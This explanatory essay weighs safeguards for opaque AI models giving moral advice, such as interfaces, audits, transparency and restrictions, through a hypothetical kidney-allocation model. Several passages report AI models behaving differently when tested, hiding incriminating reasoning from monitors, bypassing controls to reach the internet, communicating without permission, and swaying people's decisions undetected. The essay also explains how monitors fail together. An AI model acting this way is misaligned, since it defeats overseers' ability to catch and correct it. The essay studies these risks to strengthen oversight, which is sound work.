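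Designers try to prevent overreliance with *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt automatic acceptance of a recommendation. A common one makes people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such features have reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have. But three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that forcing functions made the problem worse in some studies. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

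People can still change a moral judgment after committing to it. Participants in the second and third Kent experiments judged the dilemma before they saw the advice, yet changed their judgments afterward. In Wolff's University of Regensburg dissertation, people also decided, read advice from an AI system or a person, and decided again. They often changed their minds when the advice opposed their first choice. These changes weren't necessarily mistakes, since the advice may have been good.

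Judging first may also make a model's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. The hospital might therefore show survival estimates from the start and hold back only the recommendation about who should get the kidney.

### An interface for the kidney model

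Suppose a clinician prepares the case for the committee. The interface could work as follows.

1. *Judge first.* The clinician reads both files and the survival estimates, then records a choice, the main reason for it, and whether the decision was close. The software locks this entry. In this example, the clinician chooses A because of the dependent.
2. *See the recommendation and the strongest objection.* The screen shows that the model recommends B because B would gain about ten more years than A. Next to this, in type of the same size and in equally plain language, it shows the objection that A has waited longer and supports a dependent. Each factual claim links to the relevant line of the file.
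3. *See what the model was not told.* The screen lists relevant facts that the files leave out. It might say that nobody has recorded who else could care for A's dependent, or when B last confirmed wanting the operation. The clinician can add facts and run the case again.
4. *Decide or escalate.* The clinician writes a final recommendation in their own words and explains any change from the first entry. Agreeing with the model takes as much writing as disagreeing. The software sends the case to the full committee, without a preferred patient, if the clinician and the model still disagree or if the clinician called the decision close.

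A model asked to criticise its own recommendation could choose a weak objection, so the hospital could have a separate model write the objection and have committee members check a sample. The critical questions that auditors use to test an argument would be a good starting point for these objections. Objections can also make people doubt a correct recommendation. In the exam experiment, people accepted fewer right answers when they saw both sides than when they saw only the argument in favour. If B were better placed than A in every respect, the screen should display a note that there is no serious objection.

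The model shouldn't write the list of missing facts, because models are bad at noticing omissions too. *Critical or Compliant?* tested whether six models could find the planted errors, and they detected only 30 to 68 percent of the omissions. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90 percent in one test but also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. Ordinary software could instead compare each file with a fixed list of facts that matter under the hospital's allocation policy.

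A fixed list covers only what its authors anticipated, so the screen should also prompt the clinician to add what they know that isn't in the file. A nurse could then record that A's dependent has no other carer. On Lange's account, that would be a reason to reconsider the model's advice.

The first entry also lets the hospital measure the model's influence. Suppose clinicians work through practice cases with agreed answers. In 40 of them, the clinician first chooses correctly and the screen then recommends the wrong patient. In another 40, the clinician first chooses wrongly and the screen then recommends the right one. If clinicians switch in 12 of the first 40 and 28 of the second, they follow bad advice 30 percent of the time and good advice 70 percent. A better interface would widen that gap, while one that raised both figures would only make the model more persuasive. This test can't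 show whether clinicians switch for good reasons in a case like A and B, which has no agreed answer.

### The patient's route of appeal

If B receives the kidney, the hospital should tell A in a short letter who made the decision, how the model contributed, which facts about A it used and how to challenge the result. EU data protection law gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions and to have a person intervene. The hospital could offer the same right even when a committee makes the decision.

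How a complaint should be handled depends on what it disputes. If A says the file gives the wrong date for joining the waiting list, staff can correct the date and rerun the case that day. If A thinks the hospital gives too much weight to years of life, the complaint should go to the people who set the allocation policy, because the clinician who handled the case can't settle it.

A donated kidney must be transplanted before a long hearing could finish, so patients should be able to read and correct their files while they are on the waiting list. An appeal after the operation would be too late for A to get that kidney, but it could correct A's file before another becomes available and reveal a fault that affects other patients.

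The person who hears the appeal should not have taken part in the original decision and must have the power to change the result. The reviewer should also judge the case before seeing the model's recommendation. Otherwise, the explanation that persuaded the first clinician may persuade the reviewer too.

A low number of appeals wouldn't prove that the system was fair. If only two of 300 patients appeal, the others may be satisfied, too ill to appeal, or unaware that they can. The hospital could have the reviewer examine a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged, and check whether poorer patients appeal less often.

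The experiments described here support some of these features much better than others.

| Feature | What the experiments tested | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Several forcing functions, with mixed results; people who judged a moral dilemma first still followed advice | Whether it improves moral decisions |
| The strongest objection | Arguments for and against answers to exam problems, in small groups | Whether it helps with moral advice from a model |
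| What the model was not told | Whether people notice omissions in moral reasoning, which they often don't | Whether a list of missing facts helps |
| Escalation to the committee | Not tested in these experiments | Whether the committee decides better than the clinician |
| The patient's appeal | Not tested in these experiments | Whether patients use it, and whether it corrects mistakes |

None of these experiments tested the features together. A clinician who has to make a first choice, read an objection, check a list and write out reasons may do all of it carefully for the first case of the day but click through it by the tenth. The hospital would need to test the whole interface under a realistic workload before relying on it.

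## How do transparency, audits, restrictions and interfaces trade off?

The best safeguard for a given use of an opaque model depends on how often the model errs, how much harm each error does and how burdensome the safeguard is. When an institution combines safeguards, the choice also depends on whether they miss the same errors.

| Approach | What it can detect | What it can prevent | Whom it serves most | Main cost | How it fails |
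|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirement | Bad reasons that appear in readable reasoning | Designs that hide long reasoning | Regulators, investigators, and patients who receive a true explanation | Slower or less capable models | The text misrepresents how the model decided |
| Audit | Faults that the auditor thought to test for | Use of a model with known faults | Buyers, regulators, and patients as a group | Fees, delay and access to secrets | Real cases differ from the tests, or the model recognises a test |
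| Deployment restriction | Nothing by itself | Harm from decisions the model may not make | People exposed to faults nobody has found | Lost benefits | People or the model get round the limit |
| Interface | Errors that a person can recognise in a single case | Acceptance of those errors | Whoever decides and, through appeals, whoever the decision affects | Time and attention | People follow the advice instead of checking it |

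An audit can reveal a bias, but patients benefit only if someone then repairs the model or stops using it.

### Adding up errors and costs

The formula for the harm that restrictions prevent can also compare the other approaches, once it includes what each one costs:

expected loss = N × e × (1 − d) × h + C

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *d* the share of errors that someone catches in time, *h* the harm from each remaining error and *C* the cost, including lost benefits. Restrictions lower *N* or *h*. Audits lower *e* if the developer fixes the problems that auditors find. Transparency and interfaces mainly raise *d*. All four measures add to *C*.

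A safeguard can also make a term worse. A more readable model may be less capable and so make more errors. An interface can reduce the share of errors people catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because people anchored on the score.

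Suppose a group of hospitals uses the kidney model for 1,000 cases a year. The model gets 4 percent of them wrong, and each uncaught error leads to the loss of five years of life. Without safeguards, 200 years of life would be lost to the 40 errors. The hospitals consider the following options. All the numbers are invented, and *C* converts money and lost benefits into years of life.

| Option | What the hospitals do | Effect | C |
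|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Follow every recommendation | None | 0 |
| Transparency | Buy a more readable model that does the same work, and have staff read its reasoning | *d* rises from 0 to 80% | 110 |
| Audit | Test the model and have the developer repair faults | *e* halves | 20 |
| Restriction | Let the model prepare files but never recommend a patient | *h* falls from 5 years to 1 | 100 |
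| Interface | Make clinicians judge first and show them the strongest objection | *d* rises from 0 to 40% | 10 |
| No model | Leave all the work to people | *N* falls to 0 | 300 |

The next table gives the expected loss in years of life for different error rates. In the last column, the model's recommendations are also worth 240 years of life instead of 100, so the hospitals lose more by giving them up. The lowest loss in each column is in bold.

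| Option | 4% errors | 1% errors | 8% errors | 8% errors, more valuable recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 200 | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Transparency | 150 | 120 | 190 | **190** |
| Audit | **120** | 45 | 220 | 220 |
| Restriction | 140 | 110 | **180** | 320 |
| Interface | 130 | **40** | 250 | 250 |
| No model | 300 | 300 | 300 | 440 |

If recommendations keep their original value, the interface becomes worthwhile once the error rate passes 0.5 percent. The audit becomes better than the interface at 2 percent, and the restriction becomes better than the audit at about 5.3 percent. Above 20 percent, the hospitals should stop using the model. At an error rate of 8 percent, the restriction and the readable model each leave 80 years of harm, so the choice between them depends on which costs less. The example's numbers are the only reason each safeguard comes out best once, so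 the table is not evidence for any of them.

The formula also shows why a limit on the number of cases needs further justification. If the hospitals used the model in 500 cases instead of 1,000, they would halve both the harm and the benefit. Partial use would be better than both full use and no use only if the hospitals could pick the cases the model handles best, or were using the time to find out how often it errs.

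Checks can also be partial. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that was told to count a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check saved time on average once the error rate passed 4.5 percent. One look-up caught 32 percent of defective drafts, three caught 48 percent and nine caught them all. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, though an exploratory analysis suggests that a single look-up would have used slightly less time overall at error rates of 2 and 5 percent. A committee short of time might do best to check one important fact in every file.

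### When two checks miss the same errors

The hospitals could combine the audit with the interface. At a 4 percent error rate, the audit leaves 20 errors a year. If clinicians catch 40 percent of those, the expected loss is 90 years, compared with 120 for the audit alone. But if the audit has already removed every error clinicians could catch, the expected loss is 130 years, because the interface adds 10 years of loss without preventing any errors.

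Two checks that each catch 80 percent of errors show how much this matters. If their failures are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of errors. If they miss the same cases, they miss 20 percent, and the extra check is useless. For anything in between, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the shares each check misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. For two 80 percent checks, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

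Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured such correlations in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same true or false claims, and counted how often both accepted a false one. The average correlations ranged from about 0.25 to 0.42, depending on the method and the pairing. At those values, two checks that each catch 80 percent of errors would together miss about 8 to 11 percent, at least twice the 4 percent that independent checks would miss.

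Two remedies did little to make the checks more independent. The first was to read the models' activations with probes instead of using their answers. The share of false claims that both checks accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, but this was because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated. The second was to pair models from different families. With one kind of probe, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checks accepted fell by less than a percentage point. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

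The researchers paired answers only with other answers and probes only with other probes, so they didn't test whether a probe detects what a reader of the written reasoning misses. The claims they used also had correct answers, unlike the choice between Patients A and B.

Adding more AI judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

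9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong at once on 51 of 1,000 questions, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only about 91 percent of the time. Panels of people did better, providing the equivalent of about four to six independent votes. A hospital that wants a separate opinion on a recommendation may therefore gain more from a person who hasn't seen it than from several more models.

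Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The hospital could ask two models whether A has waited longer than B and, separately, whether B has waited longer than A. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. But the test misses the error if both wrongly say only that B has waited longer, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

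The same reasoning applies to whole safety methods. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven safety methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The methods that are easiest to add to current models shared almost all their weaknesses, while a method that works on internal representations had a different pattern of weaknesses. This is a reason to invest in interpretability even when it isn't the most accurate check. The comparison is exploratory, though, and rests on argument instead of experiments.

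### Will the evidence erode together?

Safeguards that are independent today could still weaken for the same reasons. In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from leading developers, government, NGOs and universities. The report examines five sources of evidence for overseeing AI systems in general, and anyone auditing moral reasoning would rely on much of the same evidence.

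| Source of evidence | Why it helps now | How it may degrade |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Tests can reveal bad tendencies, and some harmful actions are obvious | Models recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| Written reasoning | Models do much of their complex reasoning in readable text | Models reason more in hidden internal states |
| Internal activity | Simple probes can already detect some concepts | Training may change the concepts, and more advanced tools aren't ready for wide use |
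| Memory | Systems store memories and exchange messages in text | They may store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their own parameters between sessions |
| Honesty training | It may lead models to report their own misconduct | Honesty learned in training may not carry over to real use |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to deteriorate unless people intervene, and they identify more than twenty ways this could happen. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that current methods still mostly work well, but that the pressures on them could compound. The experts disagreed about how bad the problem will get, including whether hidden reasoning will replace reasoning in text, and whether monitoring and blocking harmful actions would be enough if it did.

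The report doesn't measure whether the five sources fail independently. In a post introducing it, Jordan Taylor asks researchers to investigate which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. But the ways the five sources may degrade already suggest that some could fail together. A model that recognises when people are testing it could behave well both in an audit and during honesty training. A move from text to lists of numbers could make both a model's reasoning and its memory unreadable.

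Erosion can also happen while a model's behaviour improves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, but was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If a model makes 50 errors instead of 100 on the same tasks, but the share caught falls from 80 to 60 percent, 20 errors still get through and the expected harm stays the same. The drop in flags may also overstate the improvement, because a monitor can flag only what it detects.

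In the kidney example, erosion could make transparency worse than no safeguard. If the more readable model's reasoning revealed 40 percent of errors instead of 80, the expected loss at a 4 percent error rate would rise from 150 to 230 years. Limits on permissions are less exposed to erosion because they don't depend on reading the model, but they can fail in other ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that should have kept them off the internet.

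Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use a variety of existing methods, so that one method can cover gaps in another. Developers should also measure the properties on which their safety claims depend and forecast whether those properties will last. For instance, a claim that relies on readable reasoning should come with evidence that the next model will still need to write its reasoning down.

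They also want developers to design systems that preserve evidence, keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible and storing enough records to reconstruct an incident. Developers should keep the most informative and fragile evidence out of training. If a developer trains a model until a monitor stops flagging its behavior, the model may have learned to behave better or just to avoid being flagged. Another monitor not used in training could help show which happened, provided it doesn't have the same weaknesses. The report also calls for research into replacements, including better ways to read internal activity and more realistic tests.

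### When one approach can replace another

Approaches can partly replace each other when they reduce the same part of the expected loss. In the kidney example, the interface alone saves 80 years of life annually before its cost of 10 is subtracted. If hospitals already have the readable model and staff use it to catch 80 percent of errors, adding the interface saves at most 16 more years, even if its failures are independent, for a net gain of at most 6. A hospital that never lets the model recommend a patient also has less need to audit the model.

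But audits can't replace transparency entirely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that an effective audit needs data, decisions and processes that the auditor can obtain and trace. An auditor who sees only a model's verdicts can miss how its reasons differ from people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon and Centa Strahovnik compared people's and models' judgments on 500 moral cases. The verdicts often matched, but the reasons differed systematically, with models giving different emphasis to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping.

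Restrictions need audits or monitoring too, because otherwise nobody knows when to loosen or tighten them. Readable reasoning needs an interface that brings it to someone with the time and authority to act on it, because an error counts as caught in the formula only if someone stops it in time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't realise how significant this was, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

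*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in the US food-assistance programme and shows how different kinds of review can catch errors that others miss. In the simulation, an AI system flagged cases for staff to correct. When it flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target with AI-flagged review alone, and 25 did so when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Flagging 100 percent of detectable errors raised these numbers only to 21 and 27, because the system could not detect some types of error. The hospital should likewise have people examine some of the cases in which its monitor found nothing wrong.

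### What the calculation leaves out

Some duties don't belong in a sum of expected harms. Suppose the kidney model would save ten more years of life each year if it could use patients' religion. Using religion would then score best under the formula, although nearly everyone in the kidney interviews ruled it out. Following the model without any safeguard also scores best when the error rate is below 0.5 percent. Patient A would then have no reason for the decision, no appeal and no person who took responsibility for it, however accurate the model was.

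If duties to those affected are strict, the hospital should first reject every option that violates them and then compare the expected losses of the rest. Grant and colleagues take a less strict view, on which a large enough benefit might sometimes justify a violation, but someone would have to argue for that exception openly. Converting the duty into a few years of life and adding them to *C* would hide the moral judgment.

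The formula also depends on people agreeing about what counts as an error. The 4 percent in the example can therefore include only clear failures, and the formula can't settle who should win contested cases such as A and B. It also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. Forty errors that all fall on older patients count the same as forty spread evenly across the waiting list, though the first forty would be far more unjust.

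The trade-off can also change over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that overseers can lose their skill for lack of practice. If so, clinicians who catch 40 percent of errors in the first year may catch fewer in the fifth.

### Private moral advice

An enormous number of people ask chatbots for moral advice at home, where no institution checks the answers. Suppose ten million people ask, and 1 percent, or 100,000, receive clearly bad advice. An audit that led the developer to halve the error rate would spare 50,000 of them. An interface that helped one in ten of the 100,000 notice the problem would spare only 10,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why improving the model itself matters so much when one repair reaches every user.

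Asking another chatbot is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models tended to share more errors. The questions weren't about private dilemmas, but someone deciding whether to donate a kidney to an estranged brother would still do well to ask a friend who knows the family and may notice what both chatbots missed.

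The interface could encourage this by showing the best objection and naming the people whose views the user hasn't heard. Readable reasoning would help researchers and auditors more than most users, who can't check whether it is faithful. Broad restrictions would harm users who have nobody else to ask. Having people read these conversations to catch more errors would invade users' privacy, and both harms are hard to quantify.

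### The kidney recommendation

The hospital makes few decisions, but any of them can lead to someone's death. It should begin with the duties to have a person decide, keep religion out of the decision, and give Patient A a truthful account and a way to appeal. The hospital would have to meet these conditions even if doing so slightly raised the expected loss.

Since the hospital doesn't know the model's error rate at the start, it should begin by restricting the model to preparing files. An audit with realistic cases can then show whether clear failures are rare enough to justify giving the model a larger role. If the hospital does allow recommendations, clinicians should record their own choice first, so that at least their initial judgment is independent of the model's.

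A more readable model is worth buying if its reasoning helps staff catch errors that these measures miss. The hospital should measure that benefit with planted errors before buying the model, even if the monitorability tax is small for a transplant committee.

### An agent acting unsupervised

An agent that works for days without supervision takes far more steps than anyone can review. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one over 1,000 independent steps is about 63 percent. Later steps can also build on an earlier mistake, so the harm may grow before anyone notices.

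Human review of finished output takes a lot of work and often misses problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but 29.6 percent of the other's. It also cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible warning.

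Automated monitoring therefore matters more here than in the other two cases. Caputo points out that an AI auditor could in principle examine every decision, where the realistic alternative is often no review. Long tasks also leave more written reasoning to monitor. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI believes its monitor of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

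But a monitor may share the agent's weaknesses. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee them, those safeguards are no longer independent. It also notes that in Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection, so a human supervisor doesn't necessarily restore independence.

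Limiting what the agent can do before it starts is the most dependable protection. An agent that organises transplants might be allowed to reserve an operating theatre, which staff can cancel, but have no credentials to reassign a kidney. If it meets a moral choice that nobody anticipated, such as two patients needing the same theatre, it should stop and call a person, so the hospital has to keep someone on duty to answer.
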